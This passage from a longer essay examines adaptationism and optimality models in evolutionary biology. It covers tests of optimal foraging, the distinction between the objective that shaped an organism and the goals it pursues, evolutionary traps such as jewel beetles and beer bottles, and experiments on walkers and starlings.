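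Bialek replies that Gould and Lewontin's paper contains no equations, almost no numbers, and no calculation showing that the mosaics required spandrels. He argues that many shapes could have displayed the pictures but few could have supported the dome, so the spandrels are a good solution to the harder problem of support. He regards the critique as a caution, not an objection to optimality models. His reply shows how a calculation can expose a wrong objective. It leaves the historical premises about selection open, though, because rivers also solve a hard problem well without having been selected to do so.

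The best answer to the objection is evidence that J affects reproduction and did so when the trait evolved. Experiments like those on clutch size and bacterial proteins can show the present effect. To investigate the past effect, researchers can use the family tree of a group of species. If a trait evolved in response to some condition, the condition should have come first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, confirming this order enormously strengthens the claim. Comparisons between species can also separate rival objectives. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, cites a study of why male primates are often larger than females. The study found more support for competition between males than for the idea that the two sexes use different resources.

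A trait may also have arisen for one reason and persisted for another. Selection for J might have preserved a structure that first spread as a side effect, so evidence of recent selection does not show why the structure first arose.

### When one adaptive story replaces another

Gould and Lewontin criticise what they call the adaptationist programme, though they do not deny that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. In this programme, biologists divide an organism into separate traits and explain each one as the best design for some purpose. When a trait falls short, they explain the shortfall as a compromise with other traits, so that poor design also becomes evidence of adaptation. If one adaptive explanation fails, they replace it with another and seldom consider a non-adaptive one.

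One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy and were aggressive towards their mates the first time, but were much less aggressive to both on the later occasions. Barash reasoned that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid, when the rival could still father the young. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had learned that the dummy was harmless. Showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid would have distinguished these explanations.

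Another team repeated the work, with some changes, on eastern bluebirds and found that the males never attacked their mates after inspecting the dummy. The team proposed that replacement females were scarce among eastern bluebirds but common in the species Barash studied, so only Barash's males could drive a mate away and expect to find another. With this explanation, both results agreed with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can contradict it.

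Maynard Smith had already accepted that the most damaging criticism of optimality models was that they are hard to test. In 1990 he and Geoffrey Parker repeated his earlier defence that such models test particular hypotheses, not optimality itself. The bluebird researchers, for example, would be testing ideas about paternity and the supply of mates. This answers the charge that modellers claim to have proved optimality in general. But a good fit cannot be evidence for optimality if no misfit can count against it.

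Orzack and Sober disagree with both sides. They argue that researchers can test whether a given trait is optimal, and that non-adaptive stories are as easy to invent as adaptive ones. Someone who explains a misfit by an unmeasured side effect of growth has the same burden of proof as someone who explains it by an unmeasured benefit.

### Testing adaptationism across many traits

Orzack and Sober distinguish three claims about a trait, from the weakest to the strongest:

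- Selection played some role in its evolution.
- Selection was an important cause of its evolution.
- Selection is a sufficient explanation of its evolution, and the trait is locally optimal.

Selection is an important cause of the frequency of the sickle-cell gene, but the strongest claim fails in this case because people with the fittest combination of gene variants do not pass it on to all their children. Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the view that the strongest claim holds for most traits above the molecular level.

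To test a trait, they use a "censored" model, which includes selection but leaves out influences such as chance, migration and mutation. The model's predictions have to match the data quantitatively, and individuals must not differ in how well they fit the model. An average can hide such differences. Suppose the best policy for a wasp is to dig her own nest 60 per cent of the time and enter another female's nest the other 40 per cent. A population in which 60 per cent of the wasps always dig and the rest always enter would have the right average, but none would follow the best policy.

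In 1994, after looking at hundreds of tests, Orzack and Sober knew of only two sets of studies with the data and analyses needed to check both requirements. One was on digger wasps, which face this choice about a dozen times in their lives. The model matched a population in New Hampshire, where individual wasps did not differ significantly in their mix of behaviours, but it failed for a population in Michigan. The other was on sex ratios in 12 strains of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. Most strains followed the predicted trends, but their sex ratios did not match the predicted values, and some strains fitted the model better than others. Selection therefore seems to have been important in *Nasonia* but not to have made the sex ratios optimal.

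Orzack and Sober proposed collecting 40 or 50 such studies. If 45 of 50 traits turned out to be locally optimal, they would accept adaptationism. If the 50 traits were a random sample, this result would imply that about 78 to 97 per cent of all traits are locally optimal.

Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, a comment that first appeared in 1996, object to both the definition and the test. One of their objections, as Godfrey-Smith explains, is that the test favours adaptationism. If a model with only selection fits, the trait counts as a success for selection, even if a model with only some other factor would fit equally well. In humans, for example, selection can favour roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters, but the fair inheritance of sex chromosomes would also produce roughly equal numbers without any such selection. Orzack and Sober say that more data are needed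 when rival explanations fit equally well, and they point out that slightly more boys than girls are born, which counts against the chromosome explanation. However, their main procedure does not require comparing rival explanations. Godfrey-Smith would compare selective and non-selective models of similar complexity and count a success for selection only if the selective model fits better.

Brandon and Rausher also ask how far back the explanation should go. Suppose a population has three variants, and chance eliminates the best one before selection spreads the second best. Selection explains what happened after the loss, but not why the best variant is missing. They suggest starting from the time when all the relevant variants existed. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, replies that the tests would then cover very different periods, from under 20 years for a new ability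 in laboratory bacteria to about 200 million years for the vision of a deep-sea fish. It is unclear why each test should count equally. Zhang adds that nobody has a list of all traits to sample at random from, and that 28 years after the proposal, nobody had carried it out. These problems affect the general verdict more than the tests of single traits, which still help to decide whether selection explains a digger wasp's nesting.

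Part of the dispute comes from using one word for several views. Godfrey-Smith separates three kinds of adaptationism:

| Kind | Claim | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Selection is by far the most powerful cause of evolution, and few constraints limit it | Tests of many traits, and comparisons between species |
| Explanatory | Apparent design is biology's central problem, and selection solves it | Partly philosophical arguments about which questions matter most |
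| Methodological | Looking for good design is the best way to study organisms | A record of successful research |

None of these claims implies another. Selection could cause only a small share of evolutionary change and still be the only explanation of eyes. Looking for good design could be the quickest way to discover constraints even if most traits fall short of the optimum. A good fit for one trait is therefore one piece of evidence for empirical adaptationism, and it cannot show that apparent design is the most important problem in biology.

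### The record of optimal diet models

Optimal diet models ask which prey a predator should attack to gain energy as fast as possible. Suppose that large prey contain e₁ joules, take h₁ seconds to handle and turn up λ₁ times per second of searching. For small prey, the energy is e₂ and the handling time h₂. The predator should eat small prey as well only if

e₂/h₂ > λ₁e₁/(1 + λ₁h₁)

The left side is the energy the predator gains per second while handling small prey, and the right side is the energy it would gain per second by eating only large prey. If large prey contain 10 joules and take 10 seconds to find and another 10 to handle, the right side is 0.5 joules per second. Small prey that contain 2 joules and take 5 seconds to handle provide only 0.4, so the predator should ignore them. If large prey become half as common, the right side falls to 0.33 and the predator should eat both. The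 formula does not include the number of small prey, so the predator should not start eating them just because they are common.

In 2001 Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed the tests of optimal diet theory. The theory generally worked well for animals that eat immobile food, such as seeds, leaves, nectar and clams, but often failed for predators of mobile prey. They suggested that these predators' diets depend more on how often different prey come within reach and escape than on which prey the predator chooses to attack. For example, a fish might attack every large shrimp it meets and still eat mostly small ones, because the large ones get away. Recording attacks as well as meals would show whether the model was wrong about the predator's choices or only about its success in catching prey.

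If a predator adds small prey to its diet when large prey become scarce, as a foraging model predicts, this is evidence that the model has captured something important, but by Orzack and Sober's standard it does not show that the diet is optimal. They thought almost all claims of quantitative agreement between optimality models and data were unsubstantiated, including those for foraging models, because researchers had often tested only a trend or had not said what would count as a misfit.

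In 1987 Pierce and Ollason gave eight reasons for considering optimal foraging theory a complete waste of time. They argued, among other things, that evolution need not produce optimal foragers and that nobody can test whether an animal is optimal. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel replied that the theory's evolutionary insights should not be wasted. Orzack and Sober cite them to support the view that optimality models are valuable for working out what an animal should do in given conditions, whether or not it does so.

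This defends the models well as a standard of comparison, but it does not justify inferring past selection from a good fit. The diet record also weakens the charge that the theory cannot be tested, because the theory fails mostly for predators of mobile prey. But the models that fail there make particular assumptions about encounters and captures, and a defender could still say that the animals are optimal in some other way.

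### When revising a constraint is legitimate

When a model fits poorly, a researcher can change the constraint, change the objective or conclude that selection does not explain the trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an empirical adaptationist will look for a better model of selection, whereas a methodological adaptationist can also accept that selection had little influence. Neither view determines which revision is right in a particular case.

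Orzack and Sober accept a new constraint if there is an independent reason for it and the revised model fits all the individuals equally well. Independent measurements matter because a constraint can usually be adjusted until the model fits, as with the limit on oxygen uptake that made *E. coli* appear to maximise biomass yield. The eastern bluebird team could have made its revision legitimate by removing females from some territories and measuring how soon the males found new mates. If replacements had arrived as quickly as in Barash's species, the explanation would have failed.

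The same rule applies to changing the objective. Hodgkin found that maximum speed did not predict the density of sodium channels so well in other axons, and suggested that speed may matter less there. Brette finds this reasonable because the giant axon triggers an escape and rarely fires. Hodgkin had estimated that it sends no more than a few impulses per minute, which let in only about 1/300 as much sodium as leaks in anyway. Saving energy on impulses would benefit the squid very little, but it could matter much more in an axon that fires constantly. Researchers can measure how often an axon fires without looking at its channels, and use that to predict which axons should be built for economy. If they chose between speed and economy only after counting an axon's channels, the choice would not explain the channel density.

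Researchers also need to report the models that failed. If a wrong model has a 10 per cent chance of fitting a set of data by luck, someone who tries seven such models independently has a 52 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits. Researchers should therefore test a revised model on data not used in the revision, and compare it with non-selective explanations such as chance or a side effect of growth. For the fish and the shrimp, they could measure escape rates in staged encounters, keep energy gain as the objective and predict the diet in a lake with different prey. If that prediction also failed, and the escape rates were the same in the lake, they would have reason to doubt that the fish maximises its energy gain.

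## The objective that shaped an organism and the goals it pursues

To say that a fish maximises its energy gain can mean any of three things:

- Selection favoured energy gain in the fish's ancestors.
- Some process during the fish's life, such as learning, increases its energy gain.
- The fish seeks energy. It represents in some way how nourishing each kind of prey is, and chooses its attacks accordingly.

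More than one of these claims about energy can be true, since selection may have favoured the ability to learn or to represent the value of food. But one kind of claim can also be true without the others. Bone becomes thicker where it carries heavy loads, but it does not represent strength as a goal. A person may want to win at chess although no ancestor left more descendants by doing so. Even if researchers ruled out every other objective that predicts the fish's diet, they would still need to find out which of the claims about energy are true.

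### How a trait works and why it evolved

In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had begun its migration on the night of 25 August. One answer is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to leave and a mass of cold air had just arrived. Mayr called these proximate causes, which explain how a behaviour comes about. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve in New Hampshire in winter, so selection favoured birds that left in time. He called this an ultimate cause. Both answers are correct, and the warbler can leave on time without knowing anything about winter.

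Two years later the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen divided each kind of question in two. Biologists can explain how a behaviour comes about by studying the mechanism that produces it or how it develops during an individual's life. They can explain why it exists by studying its current effect on survival and reproduction or its evolutionary history. Optimality models mostly concern the effect on survival and reproduction, so a researcher who concluded from such a model that the warbler was trying to avoid starvation would be treating it as a description of the mechanism.

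### Carrying out adaptations

In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that many students of behaviour wrongly assume that fitness must be an organism's goal because selection tends to increase it. They accept that some psychological mechanisms have goals. They argue that present conditions cannot explain why an organism is built as it is, because selection in earlier generations determined the genes it received at conception. Its behaviour will still promote reproduction only if the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to its adaptations.

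In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) compares a mind whose only rule is to maximise offspring to a chess program whose only rule is "win". The program also needs some way to judge positions and choose moves. An animal cannot see how many descendants a choice will bring, so it has to respond to things it can detect, such as sweetness, that were associated with reproduction in the past.

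Rolls argues in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* that genes specify rewards and punishments more efficiently than they could specify actions. An animal that finds food rewarding can work out for itself how to get it, which leaves room for flexible behaviour. The goal it pursues is food rather than descendants.

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the difference with taste. If taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. A taste for energy-rich food that evolved when such food was scarce would not change this way.

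Symons gives the example of smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Tobacco and cannabis had reached them only recently, but about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, with obvious damage to their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day to get a supply that lasted 12 hours. Men who smoked also had fewer possessions, which was associated with a lower chance of obtaining a wife. These correlations do not prove that smoking prevented men from marrying. But the damage to health and the lost work are much easier to explain if the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them than if people pursue fitness directly.

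### Evolutionary traps

An evolutionary trap arises when animals respond to a cue that used to lead to good results but now leads to bad ones. The examples in *Evolution of the polycrisis* include insects that fly towards artificial lights and seabirds that cannot distinguish floating plastic from plankton.

Male jewel beetles at Dongara, in Western Australia, fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are large and cannot fly. In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males there trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass resembles a female's wing cases, as Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts. They then placed four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their report that two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six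 males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. Another male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

The test was small, but it shows that these males were not responding to their chances of reproducing. They also did not leave after failing to mate, so they did not quickly learn from failure. It is less clear what the males were seeking. They might have had some representation of a female and mistaken the bottle for one, or they might have been responding to any large, shiny brown surface. Researchers could identify the cues by changing the colour, size and texture of the objects one at a time, but this might not distinguish the two explanations, because a beetle with a representation of a female might rely on the same cues.

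Many aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. Some roads and buildings polarise light more strongly than streams do, so they can attract the insects more strongly than water does. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, insects lay eggs on these surfaces and the eggs die. Preferring the most strongly polarised surface would have worked well as long as that surface was nearly always water.

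Learning can free animals from some traps, but *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that it cannot help an animal that has only one opportunity to respond in its life. An insect that lays all its eggs on a road, for example, cannot use the experience to choose a better place.

### How closely behaviour tracks fitness

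Many behavioural ecologists give present conditions a larger role. Tooby and Cosmides quote Austin Hughes, who wrote in 1987 that past advantages are a weak explanation for present behaviour, and that biological explanations should refer to the behaviour's present effects on fitness. They also quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the varied social behaviour within a species could come from applying a single rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared, in different circumstances.

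Hughes has a point about method, because researchers can measure what a behaviour does now but often have to guess what ancestral environments were like. They can adjust that guess until it fits, as they can with any unmeasured constraint. Flexible behaviour also serves reproduction well in some cases. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave male flies a choice between females from different inbred lines. The males ranked the lines consistently, so if they preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C. Their choices let them maximise their number of offspring.

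This result fits both views, because males that follow inherited cues will also choose well while the cues are reliable. Symons makes a similar objection to research on people. Among the Yanomamo of the Amazon, Napoleon Chagnon found that men who had killed had more children on average than other men of the same age. Symons argues that many kinds of mind could produce this correlation, including one that learns and copies whatever brings success in its society. As with clutch sizes, a correlation can even have the wrong sign. Even if fever helps mammals fight infection, those with the highest fevers may have the fewest offspring, because they were the most seriously ill.

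Better evidence comes from cases in which a cue no longer predicts reproduction. Suppose experimenters bred flies so that the females most attractive to males laid the fewest fertile eggs. Males following an inherited cue would keep choosing those females, while males that could tell which matings produced offspring would change their preference. To support a rule like Dunbar's, researchers would need to show that animals adjust correctly to conditions their ancestors never met, and that simpler goals such as food or safety do not explain the adjustment.

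For humans, Symons points to industrial societies, where people deliberately have far fewer children than they could. One reply is that parents with small families can give each child more, and so have more descendants in the long run. In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this using records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. Small families led to better education and higher incomes in later generations, but not to greater reproductive success. This is evidence against the view that parents pursue fitness itself, but it is compatible with their pursuing something that used to promote fitness, such as their children's social position.

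### Walking in an exoskeleton

People normally walk at close to the step rate that uses the least energy. Selection could have produced this match by shaping the legs and nervous system, and people could also have learned it over years of walking. In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) changed which step rate used the least energy, then tested whether walkers could find the new optimum.

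Their volunteers walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second, wearing motorised frames that resisted the bending of their knees. In one condition the resistance increased with step rate, and in the other it decreased. To see the effect, suppose that changing the step rate by x per cent adds x²/10 units to the natural energy cost of walking, and that the exoskeleton adds 20 + x units. The total is

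20 + x + x²/10

which is lowest at x = −5. A walker who slowed down by 10 per cent would face less resistance but use more energy than at −5. This difference allowed the researchers to separate saving energy from avoiding resistance.

For the first 12 minutes the walkers kept to their usual step rate, even though small changes would have saved energy. The researchers then had them spend 15 minutes trying a wide range of step rates, partly by following a metronome. When the walkers could choose again, they moved towards the new optimum almost at once. They took 5.7 per cent fewer steps per minute when fast steps met more resistance, and 6.9 per cent more when slow steps did. This cut their energy use by 8.1 and 4.0 per cent respectively, compared with walking at their old rate in the same exoskeleton.

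Genetic change could not have caused this within a session, so the walkers must have some process that reduces energy use during life. Selinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out every other objective, but any alternative would have to predict changes in both directions and of about the right size. The process also has a limit. In the first 12 minutes, the walkers' step rate naturally varied by about 1 per cent, which was not enough to start them towards the optimum.

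Later in the session, the researchers used the metronome to hold walkers away from their new rate. When the walkers could choose again, they returned to it within seconds, even when this meant walking against more resistance. The body's known sensors of energy use are probably too slow to guide such a quick return, so the walkers seem to have stored a prediction. They also kept the new rate for several minutes after the exoskeleton stopped resisting, although it no longer used the least energy. They may have stored how much energy different rates require, or only which rate to use.

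Psychologists can separate these possibilities by changing the value of an outcome without letting the animal repeat the action that leads to it. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets away from the lever. When the rats could press the lever again, without receiving any pellets, they pressed it less. They had never become ill after pressing, so they must have connected the lever with the pellets and the pellets with their new value. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing, so the same behaviour can begin as the pursuit of a goal and become a habit.

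In other cases, the timing of a change helps to identify the process behind it. The young hawks that KleinHeerenbrink and colleagues studied learned to swoop during practice. An adult insect's lenses cannot widen if it moves to a darker forest, but researchers could raise larvae in dim light to check whether the eye adjusts as it grows. If it doesn't, only evolution over many generations could bring the lenses closer to the new optimum.

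### Rules suited to past environments

John McNamara and Alasdair Houston have long argued that selection favours general rules for making decisions, which need not give the best answer every time. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, note that several rules may work well where they evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new environment such as a laboratory. They add that researchers may misjudge what is optimal because they have studied too simple a setting.

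The time over which researchers measure success can make a good rule look bad. Suppose a bold type of animal leaves 4 offspring in good years and 0.5 in bad years, while a cautious type leaves 2 and 1.2. If good and bad years are equally common, the bold type has the higher average, 2.25 against 1.6. But over one good and one bad year, the bold type multiplies by 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the cautious type by 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, so the cautious type takes over. The survivors would seem too pessimistic about their conditions. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that variation between generations can favour pessimism for this reason. If good and bad conditions instead occur in different places and last for several generations, selection can favour optimism.

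An animal's current options can also indicate what options it will have later. Suppose the presence of a third food makes an animal switch from a safe food to a risky one, although it never chooses the third. The switch may be sensible, despite seeming inconsistent, if the third food is likely to remain available as a fallback. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that selection can favour choices that appear inconsistent.

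In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) gave starlings a choice between two keys, with any food arriving 10 seconds later. One key led to food 20 per cent of the time, and a coloured light showed immediately whether food was coming. The other led to food 50 per cent of the time, but its lights gave no information. The birds could not use the information to change the outcome or skip the wait, yet they chose the informative key 99.9 per cent of the time and so lost 60 per cent of the food they could have had. They still preferred the informative key when its chance of giving food fell to 10 per cent.

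The proposed explanation is that a wild predator gives up a chase once it is certain that the prey will escape. In 100 choices, the informative key provides 20 rewards. If the bird could likewise leave whenever the light showed that no reward was coming, it would wait only 200 seconds for those 20 rewards, or 10 seconds per reward. The other key provides 50 rewards for 1,000 seconds of waiting, or 20 seconds per reward. A rule that ignores time spent waiting after the light has ruled out a reward would therefore favour the informative key.

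Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the preference would disappear if the informative light came on only at the end of the 10 seconds. It did, and the birds almost always chose the key with the 50 per cent chance. In separate tests the birds preferred a light that meant certain food to one that meant a 50 per cent chance, so they understood the signals. The experiment is strong evidence that early information drives the choice.

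The evidence that the same choice would benefit a starling in the wild is weaker, because the calculation leaves out the time between choices, which was 25 seconds in the experiment. With this time included, a bird that could leave early would get 20 rewards in 2,700 seconds from the informative key and 50 in 3,500 seconds from the other, so the other key would give a much better rate. The informative key would be better only if the next opportunity came within about 3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that wild starlings probably meet most prey one at a time and seldom have to choose between two. Optimal diet models likewise rank prey by energy gained per second of handling, without counting search time. Observing how wild starlings encounter prey and when they abandon a chase would test both parts of the explanation.

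To keep such explanations from becoming just-so stories, Fawcett and colleagues recommend predicting which species should show a bias most strongly. For instance, if a bias is an adaptation to fluctuating conditions, it should be stronger in animals that rely on short-lived patches of fruit or nectar than in grazers with a steady food supply.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Suppose a fish has always lived where large shrimp contain more energy than any other prey, and researchers move it to a lake where small shrimp contain more. Its old diet fits an energy-maximising model, but what it will eat in the new lake depends on why the model fits.

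If the fish has only an inherited preference for large prey, it will keep attacking large shrimp. Researchers should then base their prediction on prey size, the cue the fish uses, and expect the energy model to fail wherever size no longer indicates energy. The model may become useful again for the fish's descendants if selection for energy gain changes what they prefer.

If the fish learns which attacks pay off, it should start with large shrimp and gradually switch to small ones. How soon it switches depends on how often it tries small shrimp and whether it can detect the difference in energy. Like the walkers in their first 12 minutes, it may stay with its old choice if its behaviour varies too little to discover a better one.

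If the fish represents the energy in its prey and seeks that energy, the change can be much faster. Eating a few shrimp of each size in a tank might be enough to change which ones it attacks in the lake, before any attack there has yielded less than it expected. It might also find new ways to reach the small shrimp. But it would go on seeking energy even in a lake where predators caught the fattest fish and the thinner ones left more descendants.
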